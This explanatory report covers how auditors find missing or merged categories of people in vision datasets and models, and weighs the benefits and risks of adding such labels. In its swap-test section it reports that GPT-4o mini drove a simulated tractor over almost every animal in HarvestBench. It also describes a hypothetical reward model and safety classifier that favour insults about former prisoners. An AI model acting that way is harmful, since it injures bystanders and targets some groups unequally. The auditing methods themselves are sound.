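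A category can appear in every column even though most of its members have no label. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake, and solve it by catching fish twice. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015) gives the usual formula:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers caught each time, m is the number caught both times, and N is the total. Suppose two teams of annotators, working independently, find 120 and 100 wheelchair users in the same set of recordings, and 60 of these people are found by both teams. The estimated total is 120 × 100 / 60 = 200, with a margin of error of about 23, so the first team found about 60 percent of the wheelchair users. Together the teams found 160 people, which leaves about 40 whom neither team found.

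*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the same method for two inspectors who check the same products for faults. But the survey *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2023) reports tests on Wikidata, a public database of facts, in which the method's estimates converged on the true number of missing entries for only five of eight classes.

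Shared blind spots are the main danger. If the guideline tells both teams to skip people behind glass, those people never enter the calculation. A milder version occurs when the same people are hard for both teams to see. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that each team finds a particular person, and let E stand for the average over everyone. Then, roughly,

estimate / true number = E[p₁] × E[p₂] / E[p₁ × p₂]

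This ratio is below 1 if the people who are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other. Suppose there are 200 wheelchair users, 100 near the camera and 100 far away. Each team has a 90 percent chance of finding each person who is near and a 10 percent chance of finding each person who is far away. On average, each team finds 100 people and 82 of them are found by both, so the estimated total is only 122. Each team appears to have found 82 percent of the wheelchair users when it found half.

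Estimating near and far separately would correct this example (90 × 90 / 81 = 100 and 10 × 10 / 1 = 100), although an estimate based on one shared person is very unreliable. *Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which estimates deaths in the Gaza conflict, is one of the papers that use people's recorded characteristics to allow for such differences. It also helps if the teams search differently, for example if one uses photographs and the other lidar.

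If an audit finds no examples of a group, that is only weak evidence that the group is absent from the data. Suppose an auditor checks 300 random frames and sees no animals. If 1 percent of all frames contained one, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, so a rate of 1 percent is still just about plausible. In a million frames, that would be 10,000 frames with animals. The 300 frames should come from different recordings, since frames half a second apart show almost the same street.

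Researchers have also measured coverage by relabelling well-known datasets. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators mark every possible object with a dot, then repeatedly add any that were missing. At least 11 people judged what each object was. Experts then checked 500 or 600 images from each dataset for objects that the old and new labels had missed.

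| Dataset | Missed by the original labels (%) | Missed by the new labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5 | 11.6 |
| PASCAL VOC | 18.6 | 9.3 |
| COCO | 13.1 | 6.1 |
| Cityscapes | 11.1 | 3.8 |

The KITTI figure includes objects in ignore regions, which its annotators deliberately left unlabelled. The COCO figure, a gap of 13 percent, may be too low, because the new labels cover 40 percent more objects than the old ones.

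Coverage also depends on what counts as an object. An earlier study, *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), examined 1,497 KITTI images with 896 labelled pedestrians and found between 42 and 683 more who had no box, depending on the minimum size, how sure the annotators had to be, and whether ignore regions counted. The cheapest correction procedure, which only asked people whether each object was a pedestrian, introduced several hundred new errors, and the researchers warn that poor relabelling can add more errors than it removes.

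### Searching the unlabelled regions

An open-vocabulary detector can search for anything a user names in words, such as "wheelchair" or "fox", even if a dataset has never labelled it. Penquitt and colleagues tested a widely used one, Grounding DINO, on KITTI without fine-tuning it on that dataset. Its average precision (AP) rose from 29.2 with the original labels to 39.4 with the new ones, probably because some of its supposed false detections were real objects. The AP of a version of YOLO trained on KITTI's original labels fell from 74.7 to 26.7.

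To use such a detector in an audit, a team runs it on the images, sets aside every detection that matches a label, and has people review the rest. The researchers measured how well this finds errors in the original labels, mostly missing boxes. They compared reviewing every unmatched detection with reviewing only the more confident ones.

| Dataset | Errors found, full review (%) | Useful candidates, full review (%) | Errors found, confident only (%) | Useful candidates, confident only (%) |
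|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 100.0 | 1.8 | 62.3 | 56.6 |
| COCO | 98.3 | 2.1 | 51.1 | 37.9 |
| PASCAL VOC | 100.0 | 0.4 | 54.3 | 37.1 |
| Cityscapes | 99.6 | 1.5 | 43.8 | 28.1 |

A full review finds almost all the label errors, but about 98 of every 100 candidates are false alarms. Limiting the review to confident detections makes it practical but misses about half the errors. Three specialised methods for finding label errors did worse than simply sorting by confidence. But sorting may put people from rare groups last, because detectors tend to be less confident about them. An auditor should therefore also review a random sample of low-confidence detections.

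These searches used the names of classes already in each dataset, so they could reveal partial coverage but not a missing category. Yen (2026), in *Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines*, studied a system without that restriction. A vision-language model named the objects in each of 5,000 COCO photographs, and an open-vocabulary detector drew boxes around them. Of 27,273 detections, 12,139 did not match any COCO box well enough. Human checks of samples suggested that between two thirds and three quarters of these were real objects that COCO doesn't label, such as gloves and trash cans. Objects from COCO's 80 classes that its annotators had overlooked accounted for only about 6 percent.

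This kind of search can find many things outside a schema, but it can't show that it has found everything, since the same system found only 38.7 percent of the objects that COCO does label. The search also returns hundreds of helmets, hats and shoes, so the auditor needs the outside list to pick out the people and animals.

Wheelchair users may be especially difficult to find. *Semantic-Drive* (2025), a system for finding rare driving scenes, reports that standard open-vocabulary detectors often label wheelchairs as pedestrians or cyclists. A search for "wheelchair" would then miss the people the detector had labeled as something else. One precaution is to collect everything the detector labels as a person and have someone sort those images by hand.

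An auditor can also check the residual category. *VOLA* (2026), which proposes predicting an object's properties instead of its class, explains that a model with a fixed list of classes must ignore an unlisted object, treat it as part of the background or force it into the nearest class. Some schemas add a class for everything else, such as "dynamic" in Cityscapes. The auditor can draw 200 random items from that class and ask people to name each one. If dogs make up 2 percent of the class, the sample has a 98 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰).

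Even datasets designed for unknown objects can be incomplete. In *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) expanded a test set for detectors of unfamiliar things, raising the number of labelled unknown objects from 433 to 1,853.

Any omissions a pipeline finds are worth checking for a pattern. *An Iterative Labeling Method for Annotating Fisheries Imagery* (2022) describes how biologists checked a detector's suggestions on a fairly complete set of underwater pictures and found 1,644 unlabeled rockfish. Some were at the edge of the picture with their heads out of frame, and 521 were very small or blended into the background. If annotators skipped the fish at the edge because of an unwritten rule, a clearer guideline would prevent that omission next time.

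Text has no labels marking the people in it, so auditors search for words that refer to them. Díaz and colleagues suggest first checking whether people appear in the data at all, then counting particular groups with lists of identity terms or classifiers. A list without "former prisoner" will produce no count for former prisoners, however often they appear.

### Searching the model's mistakes

A slice is a set of examples that share some feature, such as photographs of bicycles lying on the ground. Slice discovery methods look for slices on which a model does badly, and they don't need a list of groups to check. They are well suited to merged categories, where every member of a group has a label but the label doesn't name the group.

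*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that converts each image into a list of numbers, using a model trained on captioned pictures so that a picture and a sentence describing it get similar numbers. The method then groups images that resemble each other and on which the classifier makes similar errors, and finds the phrase that best fits each group. The researchers built 1,235 tests in which they knew which slice of the data the classifier handled badly. The method found the slice in 36 percent of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35 percent.

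Often a person has to work out what the images in a group have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 images and asked them where the model did badly. The researchers checked each guess on other images and counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points lower than for that kind of object in general. The students' guesses were correct 73 percent of the time for groups made by Domino, a slice discovery method, compared with 49 percent for another slice discovery method and 35 percent for randomly chosen errors. Three students saw each group, and for the two slice discovery methods all three gave the same description only 25 percent of the time. Descriptions that fitted more of the images were no more likely to be correct.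 A team should therefore test a suspected slice on new images before it spends money on a repair.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a newer method from Apple, starts by having a language model list conditions that might cause errors, some from general knowledge and others from captions of the dataset's images. Another model rates how well each object fits each condition, and the method keeps conditions for which errors become more common as the fit improves. When the researchers checked the method's ten best matches for each known type of failure, an average of 73 percent were right, against 63 percent for the best rival. The figure fell to 62 percent with only the conditions from general knowledge, and to 21 percent with only those from the dataset. Most of the method's success therefore depended on ideas from outside the dataset.

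Similar tools exist for text. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) studied errors in classifying toxic comments. These errors can form clusters, or slices, around one demographic group. An annotator confirmed whether selected errors belonged to the same slice. On several slices, the best methods reached competitive accuracy with only 2 to 10 percent of the available slice-membership labels.

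Slice discovery usually defines an error as a disagreement with a label, so it is weak at finding missing and dropped categories. If a detector ignores an unlabelled wheelchair user, it agrees with the labels and no error is recorded. If it still detects some wheelchair users, they will count as false detections, and a search that includes false detections might group them together. The search can therefore find a dropped category only while the detector has not fully learned to ignore it. These methods also can't analyse anything that barely appears in the test images, as the Apple researchers acknowledge. *CB-SLICE* (2026) reports finding failures that a dataset's labels do not describe, but its examples, such as errors in adding two handwritten digits, still rely on a correct answer for each image.

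### Training without group labels

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which barely changes if a small group does badly. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss on an unfavourable mix of the examples instead. One version needs no group labels, because it concentrates on the fraction α of examples with the highest losses:

minimise over θ the maximum over q of Σ qᵢ × L(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

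subject to 0 ≤ qᵢ ≤ 1/(αn) and Σ qᵢ = 1

Here θ is the model's parameters, n is the number of examples, and qᵢ is the weight on example i, which has input xᵢ and label yᵢ. The cap on qᵢ keeps all the weight from going to a single example. Any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the training data has an average loss no higher than this maximum, even if no one has thought of the group.

In an invented example, 990 adults have a loss of 0.1 each and ten children have a loss of 2 each. The average loss is about 0.12, and halving the children's loss lowers it by only 0.01. With α set to 1 percent, the robust loss is 2, and the same change lowers it to 1, so training on the robust loss strongly rewards improvement on children.

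The guarantee is much less useful for very rare groups. Wheelchair users make up as little as 0.04 percent of the people in some driving datasets. Covering them would mean training on the 0.04 percent of examples with the highest loss, many of which would be blurred or wrongly labelled. Missing labels make this worse, because the loss is high when a detector confidently finds an unlabelled pedestrian. Robust training would count her among the hardest examples and push the detector even harder to treat her as background.

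The method can work well once somebody has identified the group. Zhang and colleagues found that detectors struggled with bicycles partly hidden by a person. They trained a detector further with extra weight on such images, and its AP for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6. Further training on all the bicycle images without the extra weight reached only 28.6. These scores cover all bicycles, so they don't show how much detection of the hidden ones improved. *AIA²* (2026) tries to find such groups in text automatically by clustering examples with similar content and predictions.

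Multicalibration makes a different demand. A score is calibrated if it is right on average, so that of all patients with a predicted risk of 30 percent, 30 percent fall ill. Multicalibration requires this within every group g in a large collection G:

|E[y − f(x) | x in g, f(x) = v]| ≤ ε for every g in G and every score v

Here f(x) is the model's score, y is the label and ε is a small tolerance. Software looks for a group and a score level where the average error is too large, shifts the scores there to remove that error, and repeats until it finds no more such cases. G can contain every combination of recorded features, such as patients over 60 with high blood pressure, so nobody has to list the groups individually. The same search can test a finished model without changing it.

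The search can't find a group that can't be identified from the records, such as patients with limited English in a hospital that doesn't record language. It also needs a lot of data, because even with 100 people at one score level, the margin of error can be up to 10 percentage points.

The more serious limit is that the formula checks predictions only against the label, y. Software that predicts medical costs could satisfy the formula for every group and still understate Black patients' illnesses. If annotators labelled only 40 percent of wheelchair users, a multicalibrated detector would have to give wheelchair users an average score of about 0.4, reproducing the gap in the labels. A better approach is to run the test on a small sample with complete labels, where the average should be close to 1 and a score of 0.4 would reveal the error.

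### Changing only the victim

With a language model, an auditor can hold a scenario fixed and change only who would suffer. In a hypothetical audit, the auditor writes 200 requests for insulting notices, jokes and letters, with two versions of each, one about a religious minority and one about former prisoners. The auditor then tests the reward model, the safety classifier and the final model separately.

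| Component | Measurement | Religious minority | Former prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Average score of a refusal minus that of the insult | +2.6 | −1.2 |
| Safety classifier | Insults flagged | 95% | 20% |
| Final model | Requests refused | 90% | 57% |

The reward model favours the insult when it concerns former prisoners, and the classifier lets most of those insults through, so the team would have good reason to check the preference guideline and the classifier's categories. If the final model were the only part that treated the groups differently, the cause would more likely be elsewhere, such as in the refusal training examples.

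Pairing the requests makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 200 pairs, the final model refuses only the version about the religious minority in 70, refuses only the version about former prisoners in four, and treats both versions alike in the other 126. The difference in refusal rates is (70 − 4) / 200, or 33 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

Published swap tests, such as *HarvestBench* and *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, mostly concern finished models. The guardrail audit by Stranisci and colleagues was not a swap test, because its sentences about different groups also differed in other ways. A developer could easily run the same swaps on a reward model, but outsiders usually can't because companies seldom release the reward models behind their chatbots.

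Some swaps should change the answer. A chatbot can sensibly explain how to kill wasps in an attic but not cats, so the auditor has to decide in advance which differences are acceptable. Wording may also change the answer, even when "ex-con" and "person with a criminal record" refer to the same people. Testing several phrasings for each group would show how much of a gap comes from wording alone.

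Swapping one victim for another can also miss a model that protects neither. GPT-4o mini drove its tractor over almost every animal in *HarvestBench*, so its results could show little difference between species. Comparing the animals with an object, such as the hay bales in that test, can still expose the problem.

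## Does adding a category protect those it names?

Adding a category lets a developer measure and correct a system's errors on the people the category names, but the category can also misdescribe them or make them easier to track. Whether it makes them safer depends on how the developer stores the label and what the system does with it.

### What a label makes possible

An overall score can hide a detector's failure on a rare group, as it does for children in the nuScenes benchmark. Measuring performance on that group separately requires a label for it. Schumann, Ricco and colleagues (2021) note in *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* that many methods for reducing bias also require group labels on at least part of the training data.

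*Fairer Algorithmic Decision Making and Its Consequences* (2021), a white paper from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, describes gaps in race data early in the COVID-19 pandemic. US health officials asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local records often left it out. These gaps hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino people were to the virus until the data improved. Leaving race out of a model doesn't make it fair, because the model can infer much of the same information from postcode and income.

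But counting a group doesn't oblige anyone to help it. The white paper warns that an institution may see a group's poor results and do nothing. It also notes that interviews and small studies can expose unequal treatment without a large new set of labels.

### When the category is wrong about people

Automatic gender recognition, which infers people's gender from photographs or video, can harm people by giving them a category. In *The Misgendering Machines*, Keyes (2018) examined the assumptions about gender in 58 research papers on the technology from 1995 to 2017. According to Privacy International's *Facial recognition research erases trans and nonbinary people*, the researchers treated gender as binary more than 90 percent of the time and as unchangeable more than 70 percent of the time.

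One proposed use of gender recognition was an alarm that would sound when someone of the "wrong" gender entered a toilet. A transgender woman would be safer if that system had no gender categories at all. Keyes analysed papers, so this is a predicted harm, but *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) later found the errors in commercial products. It tested five facial-analysis services on 2,450 faces from Instagram posts in which people had labelled their own gender. The services did consistently worse on transgender people, and none could classify anyone as non-binary. They mistook trans men for women 38 percent of the time, according to The Fiji Times' *Facial recognition technology struggles to see past gender binary*.

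Better training data might reduce the errors on trans men, but it can't help a non-binary person, because both of the system's possible answers are wrong. The services may have changed since 2019, but researchers are still working on the problem. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) addresses misgendering by these systems and cites several studies of how misgendering affects people's stress and health.

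A label that differs from someone's identity can still be right for an audit. Partnership on AI distinguishes the race a person identifies with from the race others perceive. Airbnb's researchers used perceived race to study discrimination against its users, because users were most likely to face discrimination based on it. A camera also records only appearance, so perceived skin tone suits a test of pedestrian detection. *VisoGender* (2023), a benchmark for gender bias in models that link images to text, similarly labels "perceived gender presentation" rather than anyone's identity.

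Researchers can also ask people to describe themselves. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) points to Casual Conversations, a dataset whose paid participants agreed to take part and gave their own age and gender. This method doesn't work for passers-by filmed in the street by a car's cameras.

### More categories, fewer boxes

Extra categories can cause annotators to leave people out. Open Images had five classes for people: person, man, woman, boy and girl. Software suggested labels for each photograph, people confirmed or rejected them, and annotators then drew boxes for only the most specific confirmed labels. If a photograph had the labels "person", "woman" and "suit", annotators boxed the women and the suits but didn't box the men wearing the suits as people. In one wedding picture, the bride had a box but the groom didn't. Annotators could also leave out someone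 who didn't look like a typical man, woman, boy or girl, even when a photograph had all five labels.

Schumann and colleagues at Google made the relabelled set of photographs, and Pushkarna and colleagues reproduce its data card. Annotators first drew a box around every person, then recorded each person's perceived gender presentation and age range, with "unknown" as an option for both. About 30 percent of the photographs gained boxes. The table shows the change in the training images, where the original rule applied.

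| Perceived gender presentation | Original boxes | New boxes | Increase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predominantly feminine | 67,979 | 83,004 | 22 |
| Predominantly masculine | 127,468 | 141,300 | 11 |
| Unknown | 99,248 | 138,861 | 40 |

In the original figures, every box labelled "person" counts as unknown, and the new labels came from a separate round of annotation, so relabelling rather than missing boxes may explain part of the change. Still, the largest increase was among people whose gender annotators could not judge, as expected given the flaw in the old process. Schumann and colleagues suggest that women lost more boxes than men because English speakers use "girl" for women of any age, which made the labels harder to apply consistently.

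The new dataset, MIAP, still contains gender information, but a person no longer needs a gender label to get a box. The team opposes using the dataset to build gender classifiers and, as a precaution, released it with gender set to "unknown" for everyone labelled young. It left the question of how much the missing boxes had harmed detectors to later research.

### Deleting the category

A developer can also remove a category that misdescribes people, as the ImageNet team did with most of its categories for people. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that twelve graduate students marked 1,593 of the 2,832 categories as unsafe. According to The Art Newspaper, 438 of these were offensive in any context and 1,155 were potentially offensive, depending on their use. Crowd workers then rated how easily they could picture each remaining word, from 1 to 5. The team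 advised against training on the 1,081 categories that scored below 4, such as "vegetarian" and "policyholder".

That removed 2,674 categories and left 158, though ImageNet (2021) reported removing 2,702. The official dataset lost just over a million images.

Most of these removals seem right, since nobody can see from a photograph whether someone is a vegetarian. A model's accuracy can't justify keeping such a category. A classifier correctly identified 89 percent of the test images for "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times) because many of them showed distinctive old artefacts. But the ratings were an imperfect filter. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a daughter is easy to imagine but hard to identify in a picture.

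Removing categories also did little to change the data other researchers used. ImageNet had suspended downloads of the full dataset in January 2019, but older copies stayed in circulation. Luccioni and Crawford examined 65 published models trained on versions of the dataset. Only one used the cleaned version, although 20 dated from after its release. The cleaned version also kept 25,593 images from removed categories because they had a second label. For example, some pictures once labelled "cover girl" are now labelled "G-string".

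Deleting a category from ImageNet also removes most of its pictures, so a model trained on the new version learns little from them. Deleting a category of people from a driving dataset leaves them in the pictures, but as part of the background. Deletion is therefore a good way to deal with an insulting label, which no system needs to apply to anyone, but it is dangerous for "wheelchair user" unless those people still have bounding boxes under another label.

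### Easier to detect, easier to track

A car that recognises wheelchair users can also record where they go. If one person in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, a district of 4,000 people has about two wheelchair users. A log entry such as "wheelchair user, 8:05, north crossing" could come close to identifying someone without a name or a face. Partnership on AI says that members of small groups are generally easier to identify in anonymous data because fewer people share their characteristics.

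Organisations also find new uses for data and the tools built from it. The US government developed PATTERN to assess prisoners' risk of reoffending and to guide rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020, the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it in deciding whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. This case doesn't involve disability, so the danger to wheelchair users is an inference.

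Better detection does not always benefit the people detected. In *Beyond Fairness in Computer Vision*, Gebru and Denton (2024) argue that surveillance drives much of the market for computer vision, and that researchers should consider not building some systems. If a camera is meant to track people, making it equally accurate for disabled people means more of them can be tracked.

But leaving the label out of a driving dataset would give wheelchair users little protection from tracking. Anyone can already search video for "wheelchair" with an open-vocabulary detector, even if it misses some users. A car trained without the label might also fail to detect wheelchair users at all. Limits on storage would be a better safeguard, because the car needs the information that someone ahead uses a wheelchair for only a few seconds and can then discard it.

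Yang and colleagues had crowd workers label gender, skin colour and age in 13,900 ImageNet pictures, but decided not to release the labels because a wrong one could distress the person shown. They proposed a website that would instead give users a balanced selection of images. They acknowledge that without the labels, outsiders can't calculate error rates for each group. They also left out disability because they considered colour, gender and age the only legally protected traits that a picture can show, although a picture can also show that someone uses a wheelchair.

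A dataset's owners could keep such labels private and still allow audits. ImageNet's competition used a similar system, in which researchers submitted models to a server that held the test labels. A server could report a detector's miss rate for each group without revealing anyone's label, if each group was large enough to hide individuals.

### Does an audit for race work for disability?

Researchers often apply the same fairness test to race, gender and disability, as if the three were interchangeable. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, argues that anyone who applies a method designed for one of them to another should explicitly justify it. Wang gives the example of a benchmark that applied stereotypes about particular groups to every group. It turned the claim that women don't belong in science and engineering into a claim about Asians, although the common stereotype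 of Asians is closer to the opposite.

Different categories can require different counting rules. An audit by race might sensibly count a multiracial person in two groups, but counting a non-binary person as both a man and a woman could be harmful. Some rules also leave out small categories. New York City lets auditors of hiring software exclude any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. A similar rule for street images would exclude wheelchair users from every dataset that Fernández Llorca and colleagues examined.

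Disability is also an unusually varied category, with no characteristic that everyone in it shares. A "disabled pedestrian" label would combine wheelchair users with cane users, who are much harder for detectors to recognise. An audit copied from a skin-tone audit would probably compare only miss rates. For wheelchair users, the audit should also check whether the car predicts their speed correctly and detects someone pushing the chair as a separate person.

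Wang accepts that shared methods have advantages. People are more likely to use a test that is easy to run, and adding one label to an existing audit can reveal harm to a group that nobody had measured. Comparing miss rates is therefore a reasonable place to start with wheelchair users, and a team shouldn't delay it to design a special test.

### Class, attribute or audit label?

The pedestrian audits showed that a score for a small group is unreliable. Annotators may also be unable to apply the category. In MIAP, for example, they marked the gender presentation of 40 percent of people as unknown.

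How much these problems matter depends on where the label goes. A developer has three main options for a wheelchair user in a driving dataset:

| Option | What the detector learns | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Separate class | "Wheelchair user" as an alternative to "pedestrian" | There are many varied examples, and the system must act differently |
| Attribute of "pedestrian" | "Pedestrian" for everyone, plus whether the person uses a wheelchair | Examples are few or unclear, and the system should act differently if it can |
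| Audit-only label | "Pedestrian" for everyone | The system has no reason to infer the trait |

Adding a separate class can split a detector's score for a person between two labels. Suppose a detector assigns a 90 percent probability to a person being present but can't tell whether the person uses a wheelchair. It might score "pedestrian" and "wheelchair user" at 0.45 each, and a car that ignores scores below 0.5 would discard both. Engineers could have the software add the two scores, but they would have to anticipate the problem. A separate class makes more sense for a company with thousands of varied examples of that class than for nuScenes, which has very few.

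**An attribute** avoids this problem because the detector can score "pedestrian" at 0.9 and remain unsure about the wheelchair. The loss has two parts:

L = L(pedestrian) + a × L(wheelchair)

Here a is 1 if annotators recorded whether the person uses a wheelchair and 0 if they could not tell. If an annotator is uncertain, the detector loses one example of the attribute, but the person still counts as a pedestrian. Recording wheelchair use as an attribute is probably the best choice for most driving datasets, since a car can use it to predict how someone will move. The team still has to report results for wheelchair users separately, or those results will be as hidden as they would be in a merged class.

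An audit-only label is better for skin tone or gender, because a car has no reason to treat pedestrians differently by either, and a system that never infers a trait can't log it or act on it. An audit-only label would also suit wheelchair users in a system that only counts people entering a station. But the label can stay out of training only if every wheelchair user in the training data has a "pedestrian" box. Otherwise the training data will cause the failure that the audit measures.

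The nuScenes team could make wheelchair use a pedestrian attribute instead of a separate class without drawing new bounding boxes, because the dataset's schema already has attributes for pedestrians.
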